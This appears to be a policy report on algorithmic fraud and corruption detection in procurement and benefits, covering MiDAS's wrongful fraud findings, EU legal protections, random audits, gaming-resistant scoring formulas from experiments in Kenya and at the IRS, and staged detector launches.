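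Other red flags resemble ordinary features of small businesses. A village builder may do all of its public work for one council, and a start-up may list a dozen activities on its registration because it doesn't yet know which will make money. Brazil's GRAS system flags companies whose registered owners receive welfare payments. This is a reasonable way to look for front companies, but it could also flag a poor person's genuine business.

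Some detectors could favour small firms instead. Collusion tests often need many bids from each firm, so they may never flag a small cartel member. A learned model might also rate large firms as riskier if investigators have concentrated on large contracts.

The procurement studies described so far don't report false-positive rates by the size, age or location of the supplier, so the overall direction of the bias is unknown. The closest evidence is the fall in contracts for new suppliers after audits in Chile, but no detector had flagged those firms. An agency could measure the bias by auditing suppliers at random and comparing how often its detector had flagged innocent firms of different sizes. Unlike race in American tax data, a supplier's size and age are usually on record.

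### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

According to Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Michigan's unemployment agency required less human review. From October 2013, it used a system called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits while earning wages. For almost two years, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any human decision.

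According to the claimants' account, as summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' quarterly wage reports and spread the wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and properly claimed benefits for the other nine. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $400 a week, so the person appears to have hidden $400 in each of the nine weeks of the claim.

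The system then sent questions to the person's online account, which many people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If no answer arrived within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before learning of the accusation.

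State reviews later found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS made by itself were wrong, as Robert Charette reported in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2018). Its precision on these findings was therefore about 15%. Staff played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. That makes about 44,000 wrong findings in total, consistent with the Pulitzer Center's figure of 40,000 falsely accused people. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

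MiDAS applied fixed rules rather than a trained classifier, so its errors are weak evidence about the accuracy of machine learning. The harm came largely from how the state used the results. Nobody had to confirm that the wages and the benefits covered the same weeks, and the state did not make sure that people had received the questions. It treated silence as evidence of guilt and began collecting money before many people had a real chance to object. The errors in the cases that staff had handled suggest that adding a person to the process isn't enough if that person mostly accepts the system's findings.

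The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was comparable in scale. The Pulitzer Center reports that the authorities used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most of these parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Demands for repayment pushed some families into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### What a flagged person or firm can claim

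Legal protection against a wrong flag depends on who is flagged and what the agency does next. In the European Union, individuals are better protected than companies.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to face a decision with serious effects made by a computer alone. Where the law allows such a decision, it must include safeguards, which usually let the person demand a human review, give their side and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. An agency therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an official approve every flag. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data. These rights cover sole traders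 but not limited companies.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that help an official assess someone on the basis of objective facts linked to a crime. The Act's preamble also exempts tools that use suspicious transactions to look for financial fraud by companies. Most procurement detectors probably fall outside the ban too, since they score firms and contracts.

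Uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems carry stricter duties, including human oversight, record-keeping and checks on data quality. The list covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits, and some that police use to assess or profile individuals. Public procurement isn't on the list, and the preamble excludes the administrative work of tax authorities from the police category. Ranking tenders by corruption risk therefore doesn't by itself make a tool high-risk, but the tool could become high-risk if police used it to profile particular officials or company owners.

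These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). It also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which could make it easier for European agencies to do the kind of study that American researchers had to base on names and addresses.

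### Exclusion from tenders

For a supplier, the closest equivalent to Michigan's penalty is exclusion from public contracts. A firm that depends on public work may not survive a long exclusion, even if it eventually wins an appeal. In the earlier imaginary country with 100,000 contracts, a rule that excluded the winner of every flagged contract would punish the winners of 4,900 clean contracts along with those of 1,600 corrupt ones.

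Procurement law gives firms some protection, whether or not the buyer used AI. For larger contracts in the EU, a buyer must tell a rejected bidder why it lost, then normally wait at least ten days before signing, so that the bidder can ask for a review. A buyer must generally exclude a firm with a final conviction for corruption, for up to five years. It can also exclude a firm that has not been convicted, for up to three years, on grounds that include "sufficiently plausible indications" of collusion. The firm can avoid this by showing that it has put things right, for example by cooperating with investigators and replacing the managers responsible.

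It isn't clear whether a high score from a detector would count as a sufficiently plausible indication. A failed safe test would be a stronger argument than a random forest's score. To respond in either case, the firm would need to know which bids had counted against it, and disclosing them may conflict with an agency's wish to keep its scoring rule secret.

American federal agencies can suspend a contractor before an investigation ends if they have adequate evidence of misconduct. The contractor normally has 30 days to respond, but the suspension applies in the meantime. Debarment, the longer penalty, usually lasts up to three years and requires stronger proof. These rules at least require an agency to name the firm and state its grounds.

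A firm has much less protection when an official acts on a flag informally. Under the Czech and Hungarian rules for smaller contracts, buyers chose which firms to invite. A cautious buyer could leave a firm with a high risk score off the list. The firm might never learn that a tender had taken place, so it would have no decision to appeal. If it was one of only two firms able to do the work, the tender would attract a single bid, which is itself a red flag.

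## Ways to keep a detector informative once it is used

An agency that inspects only the cases its detector flags will have trouble noticing when the detector stops working. It can inspect some cases at random, design the scoring formula to be hard to game, control who knows the formula, or introduce the detector in stages, though each option has drawbacks.

### Random audits

In a random audit, inspectors examine cases chosen by lottery, regardless of the detector's scores. The results show how common misconduct is and how much of it the detector misses, even if buyers and suppliers have learned to keep their scores low. Brazil's audit lottery produced such data.

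Suppose an agency can do 1,000 audits a year and draws 100 of the cases by lot. If five of the 100 are corrupt, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 percentage points. A rise in corruption from 5% to 8% could easily go unnoticed. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of audits, so halving it takes 400 random audits.

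Extra random audits give a better estimate, but they replace audits that are more likely to find corruption. If 25% of the contracts chosen by score are corrupt and 5% of the random ones are, then 900 scored and 100 random audits a year find 230 corrupt contracts, while 600 scored and 400 random audits find 170, which is 60 fewer.

Estimating the detector's sensitivity takes even more audits, because only the corrupt contracts count. If 5% of contracts are corrupt, 400 random audits will find about 20 of them. If the detector had flagged 12 of those, its estimated sensitivity would be 60%, give or take 21 points. An agency can pool several years of random audits to get a more precise estimate, but it will then take longer to notice a change.

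Random audits also take up honest firms' time, and they miss misconduct that auditors can't detect. Auditors have to examine random cases as closely as suspicious ones, or they will underestimate how much misconduct the random cases contain.

### Combining estimation with recovery

The IRS, the US tax agency, has kept its random and targeted audits separate. It uses random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a risk model, and targeted audits to recover money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, report that the random programme covers about 15,000 returns a year and is shrinking. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers.

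Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, developed a way to use one set of audits both to find unpaid tax and to estimate its total. A random forest predicts the unpaid tax on every return, and their method groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It selects more returns from the high-risk bins but gives every return some chance of being audited. To estimate the total, the analyst divides the amount found in each audit by that return's chance of selection, much as in the correction for patrol data.

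Suppose a procurement agency audits each of 1,000 high-risk contracts with a probability of 50% and each of 9,000 low-risk contracts with a probability of 1%. It finds 100 corrupt contracts in the first group and three in the second. Dividing each count by its group's audit probability gives an estimated total of 100/0.5 + 3/0.01 = 500 corrupt contracts. This estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one year, because one more find among the low-risk contracts would have raised it to 600.

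The researchers tested the method on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. In the table, the systematic error is how far the estimates of unpaid tax were off on average over 20 runs, and the spread is the standard deviation of those estimates.

| Selection method | Tax found | Systematic error | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
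|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Bins, set for more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The bins nearly eliminated the systematic error while giving up only 5% to 7% of the revenue. But with systematic and random error combined, estimates from auditing the highest predicted amounts were typically about 19% off, compared with 25% for the steadier version of the bins. An agency that needs a single estimate might reasonably prefer the biased one. The argument for the bins is that random errors average out over the years and a systematic error doesn't. Without any random selection, the agency also couldn't tell how large its systematic error was.

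Auditing the returns with the highest predictions also raised the most money, even though, after two years of random audits, the model learned only from returns it had chosen. This feedback loop harmed the estimate more than it harmed the choice of returns to audit. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model's errors and changes in who filed returns gave it enough variety to learn from, but they warn that this may not hold in a larger population.

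The taxpayers in this test had filed their returns years earlier, so they could not react to any of the methods. The bins would let an agency detect gaming, because someone who learns to look low-risk could still be selected. They don't make the score harder to game.

### The Kenyan experiment

The simplest way to make a score harder to game is to leave out every feature that people can fake. That throws away a lot of information, since people can fake most features with enough effort or money. A more refined approach is to estimate how much effort or money it takes to fake each feature and build those estimates into the formula.

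Suppose a formula gives a weight β to a feature x, and that faking gets steadily harder the further someone goes, at a rate c. A person will then shift the feature by β/c. Ordinary regression picks the constant α and weight β that bring α + βx as close as possible to the right decision y. A gaming-resistant formula minimises the average of

[y − α − β(x + β/c)]²

so it fits the data as they will look after people have reacted. If everybody shifted x by the same amount, the agency could just subtract it. Gaming does harm because some people are better at it than others, so the agency can't tell a good supplier from a skilled faker.

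Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested formulas designed to resist manipulation on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Kenyan lenders use phone records to decide who gets small loans, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid each participant according to what a formula inferred about them.

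The researchers began by measuring how hard each behaviour was to fake. In some weeks the app offered participants a randomly chosen payment for one action, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening, while in other weeks they had no reason to change their behaviour. The researchers had also used focus groups to find the easiest tricks, and they discussed ways to change each behaviour with participants when they joined.

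Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. The same payment per action would change the number of texts sent about 14 times as much as the number of calls made, according to cost estimates in the August 2026 appendix to the latest version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability also found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

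In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted that they were high earners. Other offers rewarded people for appearing intelligent or active on their phones. The researchers randomly assigned a standard or a gaming-resistant formula, and randomly decided whether participants saw it. Those who saw the formula got a plain-language description of its weights, along with sliders for calculating their payment.

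Each formula used three behaviours. The standard formula for detecting high earners added 0.63 US cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents per outgoing text. The resistant formula added slightly less per call, 0.54 cents, and deducted only 0.11 cents per text. It also replaced incoming texts, the standard formula's third behaviour, with evening texts.

The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) for all three characteristics together. The average payment was about $3.

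| | Standard formula | Gaming-resistant formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, formula secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. The resistant formula, when disclosed, was only 8% worse than the standard formula kept secret. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) later puts the latter figure at 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 points, so the true figure could be close to zero or twice as high.

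This is good evidence that allowing for gaming can help with real people, but the conditions were milder than in procurement. Participants usually had a week to respond to a formula with three terms, and small sums were at stake, whereas a contractor has years to learn, far more to gain and sometimes an accomplice. The phone data also explained only about 2% of the differences in income and in intelligence to begin with, compared with 76% for phone activity.

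An agency also can't measure the cost of rigging tenders by paying officials to do it, but it could ask people who know the business. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, from academics to online workers, to guess the costs of faking different behaviours. The guesses were too low but mostly ranked the behaviours correctly (a correlation of 0.75). The 2026 appendix estimates that a formula based on survey answers about hypothetical payments would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement from measured costs for income, but none of it for intelligence.

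Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for many kinds of cost, even a small error in estimating these costs can make a classifier useless in the worst case. They propose choosing the classifier that does best under the least favourable costs in a plausible range. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, doubling the estimated costs and ignoring links between features raised the resistant formula's squared error from 1.9 to 10.8. Ordinary regression had an error of 3,961, in a case designed to make it fail.

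### Giving a manipulable feature less weight

Retraining a formula on gamed data reduces the weight of features that people fake, but not by enough. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that an agency does better if it gives these features less weight than the data seem to justify.

In their model, a supplier has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ. The agency sees only

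x = η + mβγ

where β is the weight it puts on x and m is how easy x is to manipulate. Raising β makes the agency rely more on x and also makes x a worse guide to η. In their illustration, a naive agency uses a weight of 1, repeated retraining settles at 0.7, and the best weight is about 0.6.

A simple case gives the same three weights. Suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m² is 0.875. After the agency has adjusted for the average amount of gaming, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + m²β⁴.

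| Weight in use | Average squared error | Weight that new data would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

At 0.7 the formula fits its own data as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit. But it also gives every supplier less reason to game the formula, which makes the data more informative. Most of the gain in this example comes from lowering the weight from 1 to 0.7, and going below 0.7 reduces the error by only about 9%.

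That last step is hard to maintain. An analyst who checks the formula at 0.6 will find that the data support 0.76, and a manager who hears this will probably want to raise the weight. Raising it would increase gaming and eliminate the advantage. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank with many competitors can't underuse its data in this way. A national audit agency has no competitors, so it can more easily keep to a lower weight.

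Ridge and LASSO penalties also shrink weights, but they do so regardless of how easily people can fake each feature. LASSO may even drop a hard-to-fake feature and keep an easily faked one if the latter predicted better in the old data. Hennessy and Goodhart show that when people later manipulate the features, these penalties can create a bias that grows with the penalty.

### Drawing the rule by lot

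Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider an agency that announces several rules and draws one at random for each case. The best mixture is at least as accurate as the best single rule, because the agency could choose to draw that rule every time. They argue that the mixture will be more accurate if the best single rule still makes mistakes and there are at least two equally good rules that some people can't game at the same time.

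Suppose one rule checks bids and another checks ownership records, a pass is worth 1 to a corrupt firm, and faking either set of records costs 0.6. If the firm knows that the agency uses the bidding rule, it fakes its bids and passes. If the agency tosses a coin to choose the rule, faking one set gives the firm only a 50% chance of passing, worth 0.5, and faking both costs 1.2, so the firm fakes neither. But if each fake cost 0.4, the firm would fake both and pass whichever rule the agency used.

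The agency could also apply both rules to everyone. That would deter the same firm, but if each rule independently flags 5% of honest firms, the two together would flag almost 10%.

Geary and Gouk give purely theoretical results and acknowledge that regulations may limit the use of random rules. Two identical bids could get different verdicts, which is easier to defend when the verdict leads to an inspection than when it leads to exclusion. A contractor that bids every month will meet both rules before long, so the uncertainty is greatest for firms that bid rarely.

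There is better evidence for making inspections unpredictable. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran a randomised trial with Chilean vendors who were selling fish illegally. Inspections on a predictable schedule worked less well. Surprisingly, so did frequent inspections, because vendors learned faster how to avoid fines. According to an earlier version of the paper (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019), an information campaign for consumers achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme, and the government chose to expand the campaign.

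### Secrecy and disclosure

The Kenyan results support secrecy, at least in the short run. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. Those who saw the formula tended to change their behavior in the direction it rewarded. The average changes were small enough to be chance, but the rise in error after disclosure was too large to be. Firms in Ecuador and Japan also adjusted when they learned exactly what an authority had found or tested for, without becoming much more honest.

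A detector's secret rules can leak. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who could get social benefits. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Audited parties also share what they learn, as procurement officers in Chile did, so inspecting one hospital may show several what the agency looks for. A detector that depends on secrecy can therefore work well for years and then fail quickly, with no warning in its test results.

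Publishing a rule has advantages beyond fairness to the people it flags. A check can't deter people who have never heard of it, and the Indonesian road audits worked because villages knew they were coming. Secrecy can also make a rule less accurate. Geary and Gouk describe earlier work on this "price of opacity", which found that the loss of accuracy can be considerable under some assumptions. For example, the 28-day deadline rule from the models of gaming classifies buyers correctly only if honest ones who had planned 21 days know that they need to wait longer. If the agency keeps the rule secret, they will stay at 21 days and get flagged.

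Most agencies could publish the kinds of conduct they look for, the databases they use, the detector's error rates and the chance of a random audit, since a firm could not learn from these which number to change. They could keep the weights and thresholds confidential but let a court or an outside auditor examine them. Secrecy matters less for features that inspectors can verify, because enough checking makes faking them unprofitable. A safe test can be public without putting honest firms at risk, although a ring may learn to pass it.

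A flagged firm still needs reasons, and each explanation reveals part of the formula. A consultant who collects explanations from 200 clients could reconstruct much of it, so it is sensible to plan for the formula to become known eventually. In Kenya, the formula designed to resist gaming did slightly better than the standard one even while both were secret, and it was only about 1% less accurate when nobody had a reason to game it. That loss of accuracy is small enough to accept for protection against a leak.

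An agency can also use what it knows about how hard faking is to estimate how much accuracy it would lose through disclosure. Björkegren and colleagues' model predicted that disclosure would reduce accuracy by at most 4% with the resistant formula, but the measured reduction in the same analysis was 8%. Such forecasts are useful but may be too optimistic.

### Retraining

Retraining is the usual response to gaming, and it can work. But each new model changes people's incentives again, so the agency may spend years adjusting to reactions that its own updates cause. In the simple case above, a naive agency starts with a weight of 1, and retraining on the gamed data lowers it to 0.53. People game less at that weight, so retraining the next year raises it to 0.80, and the following years give 0.64, 0.74 and 0.68. The weight gradually settles at 0.7, which is still not the best choice.

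In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, ordinary regression's error fell from 3,961 to 626 after one retraining, 8.4 after two and 4.4 after three. The error took around 1,000 rounds to come close to the resistant formula's 1.9. An agency that retrained once a year might accept the result by the third year, but its errors in the first two would be very large. When each model was trained on only the latest round of data, the weights kept swinging back and forth and never settled.

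Starting with a resistant formula avoids the worst of this. When the costs of faking were badly estimated, the resistant formula began with an error of 10.8, and two rounds of retraining reduced it to 2.5. An agency that can only guess these costs can therefore use the guess for its first model and then correct the model with data.

Retraining also needs labels from cases that the model did not select, or it will reinforce the feedback loop that distorts patrol data. Even with random audits, labels can arrive too late if they are convictions, because the new model will reflect how people behaved several years ago.

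### Outcomes the detector does not use

When Japanese firms learned to pass a collusion test, the level of their winning bids, which the test did not use, suggested they were still colluding.

A procurement agency could track what it pays for standard goods relative to market prices, how often new firms win, and whether completed works match the contract. Engineers can dig samples from a few randomly chosen roads, as they did in Indonesia. In the Chilean fish trial, mystery shoppers checked the vendors every day, so the measured effect didn't depend on the inspectors' reports.

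These outcomes change for other reasons too. Road prices rise with the price of bitumen, and a new firm may win because an old one retired, so the agency has to compare the outcomes with those in places where the detector is not in use. The outcomes can also become targets. A mayor whose bonus depends on low prices can buy thinner asphalt. It helps if people with no stake in the result collect the figures from a sample nobody can predict.

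### A staged launch

An agency could find out whether people are reacting to its detector by introducing it in stages. For a year, it would score every contract without showing anyone the scores, and audit a random sample. The audits would show how well the detector performs on current contracts before anyone has a reason to react. The agency would also keep a copy of the model that it never retrains.

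It would then choose half of its regions at random and give inspectors the scores only in those regions. Inspectors in the other regions would choose cases as before and do the same number of audits, so that a difference between the two groups reflects the scores and not extra audits. Each region should contain firms that mostly bid against one another. Otherwise suppliers may move their overcharging to regions without scores, as suppliers in São Paulo did when audits affected only some of their customers.

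Each year the agency would audit random contracts in both groups and run the frozen copy on them. If the economy or the law has changed, the frozen copy will get worse everywhere. If people are reacting to the detector, the frozen copy will get worse mainly where inspectors use the scores. The table applies this to the imaginary country introduced earlier, where 2% of contracts are corrupt and half of the people the detector caught either hide their corruption or stop.

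| | Comparison regions | Scores in use, people hide corruption | Scores in use, people stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt share in random audits | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity of the frozen copy | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Prices relative to the market | No change | No change | Probably lower |

Sensitivity falls with improvement as well as with gaming, because the people who stop are ones the detector used to catch. The share of contracts that are corrupt distinguishes the two, but it is harder to measure. With 1,000 random audits in each group, the agency would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 40%. To have the same chance of distinguishing a corrupt share of 1.2% from one of 2%, it would need nearly 4,000 audits in each group, and more if contracts within a region are alike. Few agencies could afford that in a single year. They could pool several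 years, sample risky contracts more heavily as in the IRS method, or run the trial in a sector where corruption is common.

The agency could borrow another part of the Kenyan design and publish the formula in half of the regions where inspectors use it. That would directly measure how much disclosure weakens the detector, but only until firms in the other regions learned the formula. Officials in the comparison regions may also learn what inspectors elsewhere are looking for and adapt, which would make the detector's effect look smaller than it is.

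The agency can track some warning signs without extra audits, such as the share of spending that buyers justify as emergencies, the number of contracts just below a threshold, and the share of single-bid tenders that become tenders with two bids from related firms. It should also record how many hours inspectors spend on each case and how often they skip cases the detector selected. Before the launch, the agency should include these measures in its plan, along with the results that would make it withdraw the detector. The trial has to last for years because some buyers will be slow to adapt.
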